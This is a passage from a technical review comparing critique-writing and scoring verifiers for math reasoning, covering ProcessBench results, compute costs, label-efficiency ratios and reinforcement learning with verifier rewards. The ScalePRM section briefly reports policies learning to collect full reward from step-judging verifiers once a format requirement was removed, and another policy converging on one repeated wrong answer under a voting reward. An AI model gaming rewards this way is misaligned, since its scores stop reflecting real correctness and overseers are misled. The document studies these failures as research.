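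The quality of the training critiques mattered too. GenRM did significantly better when Gemini could see a reference solution while writing them. Any sampled solution with the right final answer could serve as the reference, so a person didn't have to write one. Training on several critiques of each solution also helped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the critiques contain different errors, so a verifier trained on several is less likely to learn any one error.

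GenRM was also trained on error-free critiques, written by a program, for two simple word tasks. One was to sort a list of words, and the other was to join the last letters of the words in a list. The training lists had two to four words, and the test lists had five or six. Accuracy rose from 5% with one solution to 45.3% with best-of-N, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. But unlike most mathematics problems, these tasks have a short, fixed checking procedure that a model can learn to follow.

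### Taking the critique away

The version of GenRM that writes critiques was trained on richer text and also used more computation when judging, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. Reinforcement learning makes it possible to separate the two, because the verifier writes its own critiques and trains only on yes-or-no labels. Any advantage over a verifier that answers immediately must come from writing the critiques.

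Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, ran this comparison on verifiers that judge one step at a time. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO. One version of the verifier analysed the step before judging it, and the other gave only a verdict. Both used the same base model, labels and algorithm. The table gives average ProcessBench F1.

| Verifier | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
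|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Critique and verdict, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Writing a critique before judging raised the larger model's score by 12.6 points and the smaller model's by only 1.9. Xiong and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger model's stronger reasoning, which it can apply to the step only if it has room to write. The middle row is a control that separates the effect of critiques from the effect of changing the training method. The change of method accounts for about half of the difference between the first and last rows at 7 billion parameters, and most of it at 1.5 billion.

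The 12.6 points are still a rough estimate, because the results were very sensitive to other choices. Xiong and colleagues normally balanced the data so that half the labels were positive. Without balancing, 56.5% were positive, and the 7-billion-parameter verifier approved steps too often. Its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9, the same drop as when they removed the critique.

The type of label also mattered. The results above use labels that mark a step as correct if the policy's chance of success after the step is more than 80% of its chance before. Step 2 of Tim's solution cut the chance from 0.75 to 0.125, so it would get a 0 under this rule instead of its hard Monte Carlo label of 1. With hard labels, the larger verifier scored 53.8.

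Writing a critique before judging doesn't always improve a verifier. The team also fine-tuned the smaller model on a fixed set of critiques, using rejection sampling instead of reinforcement learning. That model scored 23.1, slightly below the supervised verifier that wrote no critique. In the ScalePRM experiments, writing critiques lowered ProcessBench F1.

When the verifiers guided a policy, the gain from writing critiques was also smaller, at 2.3 points in accuracy compared with almost 25 points in F1. Xiong and colleagues had the policy write its solutions in chunks, with up to five new attempts at any chunk the verifier rejected. The 7-billion-parameter policy solved 73.3% of 500 MATH problems alone, 76.7% with the supervised scoring verifier and 79.0% with the verifier that wrote critiques.

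In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with supervised training. They trained a verifier, also called GenPRM, on critiques by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. Each critique came with a short program to check the step, and GenPRM could run such programs when judging. The team kept a solution only if QwQ-32B's verdicts agreed with the Monte Carlo labels on every step, which removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples. They then varied what the 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on and what it wrote before each verdict. Versions that wrote something first were scored with eight samples per step.

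| Trained on | Writes before the verdict | Average ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Nothing | 60.0 |
| Labels and code | Code, which it runs | 69.6 |
| Labels and critiques | A critique | 78.8 |
| Labels, critiques and code | A critique | 79.3 |
| Labels, critiques and code | Code, without running it | 61.5 |
| Labels, critiques and code | A critique and code, which it runs | 80.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the critiques, and the code adds a little more. The fourth and fifth rows describe the same trained model, which benefits little from its training on critiques unless it writes one before judging. It scores 79.3 when it writes a critique and 61.5 when it skips the critique and writes code that it doesn't run. The lower score is barely better than that of the verifier trained on labels alone.

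That comparison exaggerates the point, because GenPRM was never trained to judge without a critique. Math-Minos was, on 440,000 labelled solutions, so it is the fairer test of how much critique training helps when the verifier doesn't write a critique before judging. Its gains of one or two points in best-of-N are on a different scale from F1, but they also suggest that training on critiques has a small effect by itself.

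The verifier that wrote nothing before judging was at a further disadvantage in the GenPRM experiment. Every version started from a model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering, but this verifier had to answer immediately. It also couldn't benefit from averaging several samples. With one sample per step, the full GenPRM scored 75.2, so its lead was about 15 points instead of 20.

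Other verifiers combine imitation with reinforcement learning. For *DeepCritic* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiques each step, critiques it again in more depth, and merges the two critiques. A smaller model learns the format of a careful critique by imitating the merged versions, then goes through reinforcement learning. *VRPRM* (2025) applies a similar method to problems with images. It uses a small set of written critiques to start the verifier reasoning, then 40,000 examples without critiques for reinforcement learning. In both methods, the verifier learns to write out its reasoning from the supplied critiques, and training on yes-or-no labels then improves that reasoning.

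### What the writing costs

If the advantage depends on writing at use, the fair comparison is with other ways to spend the same computation. The simplest is to write more solutions and take a vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. If a critique takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ critiques each cost as much as

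$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

solutions without critiques. In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions to MATH problems, and a fine-tuned copy of it wrote the critiques. They set $\lambda$ to 2, so eight solutions with 32 critiques each cost as much as 520 solutions.

The generative verifier matched voting with a quarter of the solutions when the compute used to write critiques was left out. When Singhi and colleagues included it, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The test set had 128 problems, so the gain is at most about five problems.

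A verifier can pull ahead eventually because voting stops improving. Here it levelled off at around 128 solutions.

The pattern was the same for other models and problems. "Prompted" in the table means the model wrote critiques without training as a verifier.

| Model that solves and verifies | Problems | Compute to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
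| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Critiques help more on harder problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the fine-tuned Llama verifier solved up to 30% more problems than voting. On AIME 2024 it almost doubled voting's score, even though it was trained only on MATH. But a verifier can't pick a correct solution if the policy never writes one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that small policies with a verifier came close to larger ones on easier problems, while the largest policy kept its advantage on hard ones.

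Critiques became worthwhile at a much lower multiple of the compute for QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model in the table. But AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a 2.5% gain is less than one problem.

Part of the reason may be that QwQ-32B was checking its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) prompted 37 models to judge their own solutions and those of other models. They measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a policy is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted solutions are correct and the gain is 22 percentage points.

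The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions, but considerably more from judging solutions by another model family. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already checked their own work while writing it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A model is also more likely to accept a mistake that resembles its own reasoning. Singhi and colleagues always used the same underlying model to solve and to verify, so their results may understate the value of critiques from a different model.

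Singhi and colleagues found that, as the total compute $C$ increased, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of critiques per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each. A verifier can also use more compute to write a longer critique, as in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025).

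Like voting, scoring solutions without writing critiques takes little compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, with a scoring verifier of 1.5 billion. The policy took 1,434 seconds to write 32 solutions to an AIME problem. The scoring verifier judged them all in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to write two critiques of each.

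On AIME 2025, choosing the solution that the scoring verifier rated highest gave 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% from voting. Combining the verifier's scores with voting gave 69.1%. The combined method picks the answer whose solutions have the highest average score, after a penalty for answers that few solutions reached. This protects against a single wrong solution with a very high score.

The combination beat Heimdall when the budget was less than 22.5 minutes per problem, and Heimdall did better with more time. Montgomery and colleagues report the largest advantage, 15.3 points, at 13.8 minutes. According to their timings, Heimdall has only one or two solutions to judge by then, while the scoring verifier can choose from 16. Heimdall has fewer because critiques take time to write, so the gap doesn't mean that its judgements are worse. The two verifiers also differ in size and training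 data, so the experiment compares two systems a user might choose but doesn't isolate the effect of critiques.

### Where scoring verifiers keep up

Generative verifiers don't always judge better, even when computation isn't limited. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B write critiques of steps from PRM800K and kept the critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on these critiques, then applied direct preference optimization, which makes critiques with correct verdicts more likely and those with incorrect verdicts less likely.

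With ten critiques per step, the R-PRM verifier scored 65.2 on ProcessBench after the first training stage and 70.4 after the second. The Qwen team's scoring verifier trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. (She et al. list it at 58.5, but the four scores in their table average 56.5.) With the same human labels, the critiques and the extra training stage together added about 14 points.

The Qwen team's other 7-billion-parameter scoring verifier, trained on its larger, filtered dataset, scored 73.5 and beat R-PRM without writing critiques. On Omni-MATH, R-PRM found 55.5% of the errors and the scoring verifier found 55.2%, but R-PRM accepted only 65.6% of the sound solutions, compared with 83.0% for the scoring verifier. Preference training had made R-PRM stricter. Before that training, it accepted 75.5% of the sound solutions and found 40.1% of the errors.

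Some of R-PRM's advantage over the PRM800K verifier may also come from She and colleagues' decision to count a step as correct if its score was above 0.5. R-PRM's results barely change with the threshold, but the PRM800K verifier tends to give high scores to wrong steps and needs a higher threshold. On PRMBench, a benchmark of specific reasoning flaws such as circular logic and missing conditions, the PRM800K verifier's result was 58.3 at a threshold of 0.5 and 8.2 points higher at its best threshold, or about 66.5, almost level with R-PRM's 66.8. Choosing the threshold on the test data inflates the PRM800K verifier's result, but a small, separate set of labelled solutions would be enough to choose one fairly.

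Best-of-8 results are similarly close. R-PRM averaged 49.6% over six problem sets, while voting and the Qwen team's stronger scoring verifier each averaged 48.0%. R-PRM's lead over that verifier comes entirely from the two smallest sets, where it solved one more of 30 AIME problems and three more of 40 from the AMC, another American competition. On the other four sets, the scoring verifier averaged 0.3 points higher.

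The next table gives ProcessBench scores for the main verifiers discussed so far. They differ in base model, training data and amount of computation, so the ranking doesn't measure the effect of critiques.

| Verifier | Parameters | Critiques at use | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepWiser (Xiong and colleagues) | 7 billion | One per step | 61.9 |
| R-PRM (She and colleagues) | 7 billion | Ten per step | 70.4 |
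| Qwen team's scoring verifier | 7 billion | None | 73.5 |
| GenPRM (Zhao and colleagues) | 7 billion | One per step | 75.2 |
| Qwen team's scoring verifier | 72 billion | None | 78.3 |
| GenPRM | 7 billion | Eight per step | 80.5 |
| GenPRM | 32 billion | Eight per step | 82.6 |
| Fan and colleagues' verifier (2026) | 4 billion | Yes | 85.2 |

The top three results all come from verifiers that write a critique before judging. But at 7 billion parameters, GenPRM with one critique per step scores less than two points higher than the Qwen team's scoring verifier. GenPRM needed far fewer training examples, but it depended on critiques from a much larger reasoning model.

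In StepWiser, Xiong and colleagues compared their verifier with an earlier one that was trained only on outcome labels and scored 43.9, and they concluded that step labels provide a much more effective signal. Fan and colleagues reached their result with outcome labels alone, which complicates that conclusion. They started from a newer and stronger model, so the base model may matter more than either the type of label or the source of the critiques.

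General reasoning models can do well without such training. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when prompted to find the first error, higher than any verifier in the table. Much stronger models have appeared since, so ProcessBench is now more useful for comparing ways to train small verifiers than for finding the limits of what models can check.

Small scoring verifiers remain in use because some methods need many judgements. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that guides a policy by scoring each step as the policy proposes it and sometimes asking for another. Its main step verifier is the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scoring model from early 2025. The method allows up to five proposals per step, and a typical MATH solution has about eight steps, so one solution can require 40 judgements. A verifier that wrote eight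 critiques per judgement, as in GenPRM's best results, could have to write 320 critiques for that solution.

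## Data-scaling curves: how many labels a critique replaces

A verifier that writes critiques is slow to run, but it may need far fewer labels to train. Researchers test this by training verifiers on datasets of increasing size and plotting accuracy against the number of labels. If a new method needs 5,000 examples to match the accuracy the standard method reaches with 50,000, they count each of its examples as worth ten ordinary ones. Theoretical sample bounds give little guidance because they are far higher than the number of labels real verifiers need. Published ratios range from about seven, for Math-Minos's learning curve, to nearly 90.

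### Training ThinkPRM on 1,000 critiques

ThinkPRM, the verifier introduced in *Process Reward Models That Think*, has the highest ratio. The team started from four reasoning models: Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview and three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

These models can judge solutions without further training, but not reliably. They sometimes solved the problem instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. The smallest model failed to give a usable verdict more than half the time. In one of the paper's examples, the 14-billion-parameter model expressed doubt about three of the five steps in a faulty solution, then approved it "with some reservations".

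To make training data, the team prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to critique PRM800K solutions step by step and stop at the first error. They sampled four critiques of each solution and kept a critique only if it had a readable verdict for every step, all its verdicts matched the human labels, and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, about half of them on flawed solutions. These average 1,037 tokens and cover 8,099 labelled steps, of which 625 are wrong. The team acknowledges that some critiques with unsound reasoning may have passed, because the filter checked only the verdicts.

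The team fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model for three passes over the critiques, which took an hour and a half on one GPU. For comparison, they trained the same base model as a scoring verifier on all of PRM800K, which has about 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions.

ThinkPRM scored 87.3 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and 85.7 on Omni-MATH, up to 8 points above the scoring verifier. With 2,000 test solutions, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. These scores aren't comparable with the ProcessBench results in earlier sections, because the team appears to have scored only the final yes or no. Random guessing gets 39.1 and 32.7 in the team's results, but it would get about 11 if it had to name the wrong step among eight.

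The evidence from choosing solutions is weaker. On 100 MATH problems, best-of-N was at least as accurate with ThinkPRM as with the scoring verifier at every number of solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version was also about 5 points better at guiding a policy step by step. Outside mathematics, ThinkPRM led by 8% on 86 physics questions (about seven questions) and by 4.5% on 200 programming tasks (about nine tasks), but each lead is only about one standard error. The physics gap is also largest at 32 solutions per question, where the scoring verifier's accuracy fell sharply.

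The team names three limitations. First, ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1 because they come from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which makes it hard to rank several solutions that all look sound. Second, after ThinkPRM rejects one step, it becomes more likely to reject the next, so a mistaken objection to step 2 can lead it to misjudge step 3. Third, writing critiques requires computation, which the team considers worthwhile.

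### What the step labels still do

ThinkPRM does not train directly on yes-or-no labels, but it depends on them to select its critiques. To test how much this selection matters, the team built two larger training sets: 65,000 critiques whose verdicts matched every step label, and 128,000 whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, regardless of their verdicts on earlier steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier guided a policy much better when trained on the smaller set than on the larger one.

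Most critiques that match every step label would also pass the outcome test. So if both sets came from the same pool, the larger set contained most of the smaller one, and the additional critiques did harm. The step labels filtered out critiques that reached the right final verdict but misjudged individual steps along the way.

Step labels seem to matter less when the critique ends in one verdict on the whole solution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained verifiers of this kind on 34,286 critiques filtered by outcome. They also trained the same base models with ThinkPRM's recipe on 35,666 critiques. On GSM8K and MATH, the verifiers trained on outcome-filtered critiques were slightly better at best-of-N, and both kinds beat scoring verifiers.

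Filtering by steps can also distort the training data. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on 14 subjects, including law and health, with step labels from Llama-3.1-70B instead of people. Longer solutions have more verdicts that must match, so the filter discarded mainly long solutions. It kept 94,156 critiques, compared with 171,780 for the outcome filter. ThinkPRM's recipe then did worse than the scoring verifiers. Its gain over voting tended to be smaller in subjects where the filter had changed solution lengths more (correlation −0.63). This test covers more subjects than ThinkPRM's physics and programming results, but its labels are noisier.

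Increasing the number of critiques from 1,000 to 65,000 improved ThinkPRM's best-of-N accuracy on MATH but reduced its accuracy outside mathematics. The ThinkPRM team attributes the drop to the narrow range of the additional data.

### Critiques as input to a scorer

In an older design, the scoring model reads a finished critique along with the response. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) used this design for chat models, where the training data are preference labels. A language model critiqued each response in a pair without seeing which one people had preferred, and the reward model then learned to score the preferred response higher. The reward model needs critiques from the same language model whenever it is used.

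The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs without critiques, then looked for how many pairs it needed to match the accuracy of a model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques. Accuracy is the share of the roughly 3,000 pairs in the RewardBench benchmark for which the model scores the better response higher.

| Model that wrote the critiques | Plain pairs that match 5,000 critiqued pairs |
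|---|---|
| Command R (35 billion parameters) | About 62,000 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | About 62,000 |
| Command R+ (103 billion parameters) | About 90,000 |
| GPT-4-turbo | More than 200,000 |

Each pair has two critiques, so one GPT-4 critique is worth about 20 plain pairs and one Command R+ critique about nine. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that one good critique is worth about 40 is therefore too high, even for GPT-4. When the team added Command R+ critiques to the larger datasets too, the advantage shrank and had roughly disappeared by 200,000 pairs. Five thousand pairs with GPT-4 critiques were still ahead at that point.

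Poor critiques lowered accuracy. A small LLaMA model fell from 54.5% to 43.1% on reasoning tasks when given critiques by LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Critiques also helped little when the reward model started from Command R, which had already been trained on a great deal of preference data. In that case, the version without critiques beat every version with them in three of RewardBench's four categories. These results come from an early stage of the field, and the best reward models of October 2024 already scored well above all of the models in the study.

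Because a larger model writes the critiques, the scorer may be passing on that model's judgement. The team tested this by asking Command R+ to score the responses itself, and its accuracy on reasoning was 6.7%. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing because Command R+ often gave both responses the same score, which the team counted as a failure. The low accuracy therefore doesn't rule out that the scorer was relying on Command R+'s judgement.

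*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to write its own critiques, so it doesn't need a second model at the time of use. The model first learns to write critiques by imitating Llama-3.1-405B. It then critiques the training responses itself, and its scoring component learns from those critiques. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 points higher than a plain reward model's with 8 billion parameters, and 5.84 points higher with 70 billion. Best-of-16 gains were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points.

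Training the scoring component on the teacher's critiques instead lowered accuracy by 5.60 and 3.03 points, because the scorer learned to rely on better critiques than it would receive in use. At 8 billion parameters, the loss was larger than the gain from critiques. *MM-RLHF* also trains its scoring component on supplied critiques, although the model has to write its own later.

### Large ratios from small gains

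Training on 5,000 pairs with critiques by Command R+ worked as well as training on 90,000 pairs without critiques, yet adding the critiques raised average accuracy by only 6.2 points. The ratio is large because the model trained without critiques improves slowly with more data, so it would need many more labels to match even a small gain in accuracy.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, measured how flat such curves can be. They trained scoring verifiers for problems with images on Monte Carlo labels. The full dataset had 565,000 solutions and 3.2 million step labels. Some verifiers trained on random subsets, and others on subsets that the team selected with the formula

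$$\big(p(1-p) + 0.05\big)\,R,$$

where $p$ is the share of a solution's steps labelled correct and $R$ is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. The first factor favours solutions that mix right and wrong steps, and the second favours those whose positive labels are reliable. If $R$ is 0.8, a solution with half its steps labelled correct scores 0.24, while one with every step labelled correct scores 0.04.

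The table gives F1 on a benchmark of human step labels for two base models.

| Share of data | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, selected | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | – | 65.6 | – |

InternVL scores only 1.8 points lower when trained on a random 5% of the data than on all of it, so any method that added 1.8 points at that size could be said to save 95% of the labels. Selecting examples, without using critiques, was enough for 10% of the data to match the full dataset. Qwen's curve for random subsets is much steeper at first, so the same dataset would produce a different ratio with a different base model.

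ThinkPRM's 1,000 examples were also selected to balance sound and flawed solutions and to include only those where QwQ's judgments matched the human labels. Some of the apparent advantage of critiques over labels may therefore come from the choice of solutions. Training the scoring verifier on the same 1,000 solutions would show how large this effect is.

### Labels, tokens and compute in one case

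The size of the saving also depends on what one counts. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM and its scoring counterpart illustrate this, although calculating the totals requires some assumptions.

The first is that the 8,099 step labels cover only the critiques that passed the filter, but the team also needed labels to reject the others. Its larger run kept 65,000 critiques. If the team sampled four critiques for each of PRM800K's 98,000 solutions, about one in six passed. At that rate, getting 1,000 critiques that pass requires about 6,000 attempts on 1,500 solutions, which have about 11,000 step labels.

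The usual rule of thumb for compute is six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token a model reads or writes at inference. Suppose that a problem and its solution total 300 tokens, and that rejected critiques are as long as accepted ones.

| Quantity | ThinkPRM | Scoring verifier | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels on the training examples | 8,099 | 712,000 | 88 times fewer |
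| Step labels including rejected critiques | 11,000 | 712,000 | 65 times fewer |
| Tokens the verifier learns to predict | 3.1 million | 0.7 million | 4 times more |
| All tokens processed in training | 4 million | 29 million | 7 times fewer |
| Operations for training | 0.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 7 times fewer |
| Operations including critique writing | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3 times fewer |

An 88-fold saving in labels thus becomes a saving of about threefold in compute. ThinkPRM's critiques usually run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens each, the extra computation cancels the compute saving after about 30,000 judgements, or best-of-32 on roughly 900 problems. When Lee and colleagues timed their own verifiers, ThinkPRM's recipe took 0.0306 seconds per solution, about 60 times as long as a scoring verifier.

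Training takes at most a few hours on one GPU in every case. Human step labels cost far more, so the first two rows matter most if people have to supply the labels. If a program can produce labels cheaply, as with answer checking, needing fewer of them saves much less.

Some methods use more computation to reduce or eliminate the need for labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains on critiques without any human labels. Some of its versions generate 16 critiques for each of 64,000 solutions and use the agreement among them to select one. These versions generate about a million critiques to produce about 63,000 training examples, so counting only labels would understate the resources they need.

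### What the models already knew

Like Fan and colleagues' verifier, ThinkPRM must have had most of its ability before this training. The team's results before and after fine-tuning give some idea of how much the base models contributed. The scores are for OlympiadBench, and an output counts as unusable if it never ends or has no readable verdict.

| Base model | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable before | Unusable after |
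|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| R1-distilled, 7 billion | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-distilled, 14 billion | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

The smallest model's 71-point gain came mostly from learning to finish its critique and state a verdict, since it can't have learned that much mathematics in half an hour of training. The 14-billion-parameter model was already a fair judge, and a better prompt made it a good one. When the team asked it to find the first wrong step before giving a verdict, it scored 77.7 on OlympiadBench and 76.6 on Omni-MATH without any fine-tuning.

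The scoring verifier was at most 8 points behind ThinkPRM, so it scored about 78 or higher. With the right prompt, the base model came close to this score without using any labels, whereas the scoring verifier was trained on 712,000 labels. (The comparison slightly favours the base model, because its prompt was the best of three on the test data.) The 88-to-1 ratio therefore mainly measures how much of its earlier training a model can use when it is allowed to write before judging.

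The choice of model that wrote the critiques seems to explain less of the improvement. QwQ-32B-Preview improved by more than 20 points after training on its own filtered critiques, so a stronger teacher wasn't necessary. The 14-billion-parameter model also finished 14 points above QwQ, so it can't have done so by copying QwQ's judgement alone. QwQ's result is probably lower than it should be, though, because the team found the model hard to fine-tune and it still gave many unusable outputs.

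In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoided using a stronger teacher. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote ten critiques of each response in their preference data, each with a score from 1 to 10. The team kept only the pairs where the preferred response had the higher average score, then had the model rank or summarise its critiques to improve them. They then trained the same model to write critiques and to score responses using those critiques.

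On RewardBench, the resulting reward model reached 90.5%, compared with 86.4% for a plain one trained on the same preference data. It beat the plain model's score with a tenth of the data. But the full set of labels had added only 2.4 points to the 84.0% that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored as a judge with no reward training, so there was little for critiques to replace. The method also generated 20 critiques per preference label before any refinement.

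Fan and colleagues trained on outcome labels without critiques, so a capable base model may not need critiques to imitate. No 2026 study appears to have fine-tuned an ordinary model and a reasoning model of the same size on the same critiques to isolate the base model's contribution.

The best evidence that critiques save labels when the base model is held fixed comes from Lee and colleagues. They trained each kind of verifier on all 14 subjects together and then on one subject at a time. With only one subject's data, scoring verifiers lost a lot of accuracy, while verifiers that wrote critiques lost little and even improved in some subjects. All of them started from the same reasoning model, so its earlier training can't explain the difference by itself. That training could still explain why writing critiques helps so much, since a model that had never learned to reason at length would have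 less to put in them.

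## Reinforcement-learning experiments where the verifier supplies the reward

Supplying the reward in reinforcement learning is harder for a verifier than picking among finished solutions, because the policy changes in response to the scores. Pan and colleagues point out that the policy drifts away from the solutions the verifier trained on, so the verifier has to extrapolate. If it wrongly approves some kind of solution, the policy will write more of that kind. Math-Minos gained less than two points from critiques when its verifier supplied the reward, but that verifier didn't write critiques when scoring. Verifiers that write a critique before each reward have produced larger gains, and also some severe failures.

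### Three verifiers from one dataset

*ScalePRM*, released in December 2025 and since revised, makes the most direct comparison. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B critiqued every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. A majority vote among the critiques decided whether each step counted as correct. The team then picked one critique at random from those that agreed with the majority on every step.

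Suppose all 16 critiques accept step 1 of Tim's solution, 11 reject step 2, nine reject step 3 and 12 reject step 4. By majority vote, step 1 is labelled correct and the other three incorrect, and only critiques that match all four labels can enter the training data. This removes the five critiques that overlooked the word "each" in step 2. If most of the 16 had overlooked it, step 2 would have been labelled correct. The team checked 788 steps by hand without seeing the labels, and agreed with 89% of the voted labels and 76% of those from a single critique.

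The team used this data to train three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One gives only a final verdict on the solution, one gives a verdict on each step and then a final verdict, and one explains each step before judging it. The solutions and labels are the same for all three.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 other problems, using each verifier in turn to supply the reward. For comparison, they trained the model with rewards from ground-truth answers. The three benchmarks in the table are MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The set of six also includes AMC 2023, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

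| Source of the reward | ProcessBench F1 | Policy on three benchmarks | Policy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, final verdict only | – | 33.5% | – |
| Verifier, step verdicts | 67.5 | 34.0% | 44.1% |
| Verifier, critiques and step verdicts | 65.7 | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| Ground-truth answers | – | 38.0% | 43.9% |

The verifier that wrote critiques was worse at finding errors but better as a reward. The team tried six ways of making the training data, and the version without critiques scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher on ProcessBench each time. Its lead was largest when the critiques came from a single attempt with no vote, which suggests that bad critiques do more harm to a verifier that learns to write them than to one that learns only the verdicts.

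The size of the reinforcement-learning gain is less certain. In the paper's main table, which reports one attempt per problem, the seven-point gap on three benchmarks works out to only three points (45.1% against 42.1%). The two policies differ by only one problem on each AIME set. The paper's averages over 16 attempts per problem are less noisy, and across all six benchmarks they come to 45.2% with critiques, 40.3% with step verdicts alone and 41.4% with ground-truth answers. The best estimate is probably that critiques gain about five points over step verdicts and four over ground-truth answers, although this seems to rest on one training run per reward.

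### Why the order might reverse

The team's explanation is that critiques provide richer feedback. But the policy doesn't receive any of that feedback in this comparison. Its reward for a solution is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid format}]\cdot y,$$

where $y$ is the verifier's final verdict, 1 or 0. All three verifiers give the policy one bit per solution, so critiques can help only by making that bit more accurate or harder to exploit.

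The simplest explanation is more accurate verdicts. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can locate the first wrong step, but the reward depends only on whether it approves the whole solution. A verifier could often blame step 3 for an error in step 2 and still be right to reject the solution. The paper doesn't report how often each verifier's final verdict was correct on the policy's own solutions, which would test this explanation.

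Some evidence suggests that critiques do not make verifiers harder to exploit. When the team dropped the format requirement, the policy learned to get full reward from both step-judging verifiers, the one that wrote critiques and the one that didn't, within 50 to 100 updates. It took until about update 400 to do the same with the verifier that gave only a final verdict.

The team showed that not just any reward would have improved this policy. Rewards decided by coin flips left it at its starting accuracy of about 30%. Rewarding answers that matched the most common of 16 worked at first, but after 150 updates the policy had learned to write the same wrong answer every time. Voting was therefore useful for preparing the verifier's training data but not as a reward during reinforcement learning.

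It may seem odd that a verifier could outperform the correct answers. One reason is that an answer check rewards false-positive solutions, which a verifier that reads the reasoning can reject. Answer checks also miss correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three standard answer-checking programs and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But the programs recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on Skywork-OR1, the collection that supplied ScalePRM's problems. (Those answers came from a stronger model than ScalePRM's policy, and weaker models tend to write answers that are easier to match.)

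The verifier also had information that the answer check lacked, because it had learned from a 32-billion-parameter model. Its reward formula includes a format requirement that the ground-truth reward formula doesn't. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Rewards that use the step verdicts

The ScalePRM team also tried three ways to give the policy the step verdicts themselves. The simplest adds the share of correct steps to the reward. If the verifier accepts $k$ of $n$ steps,

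$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid format}]\cdot\left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right).$$

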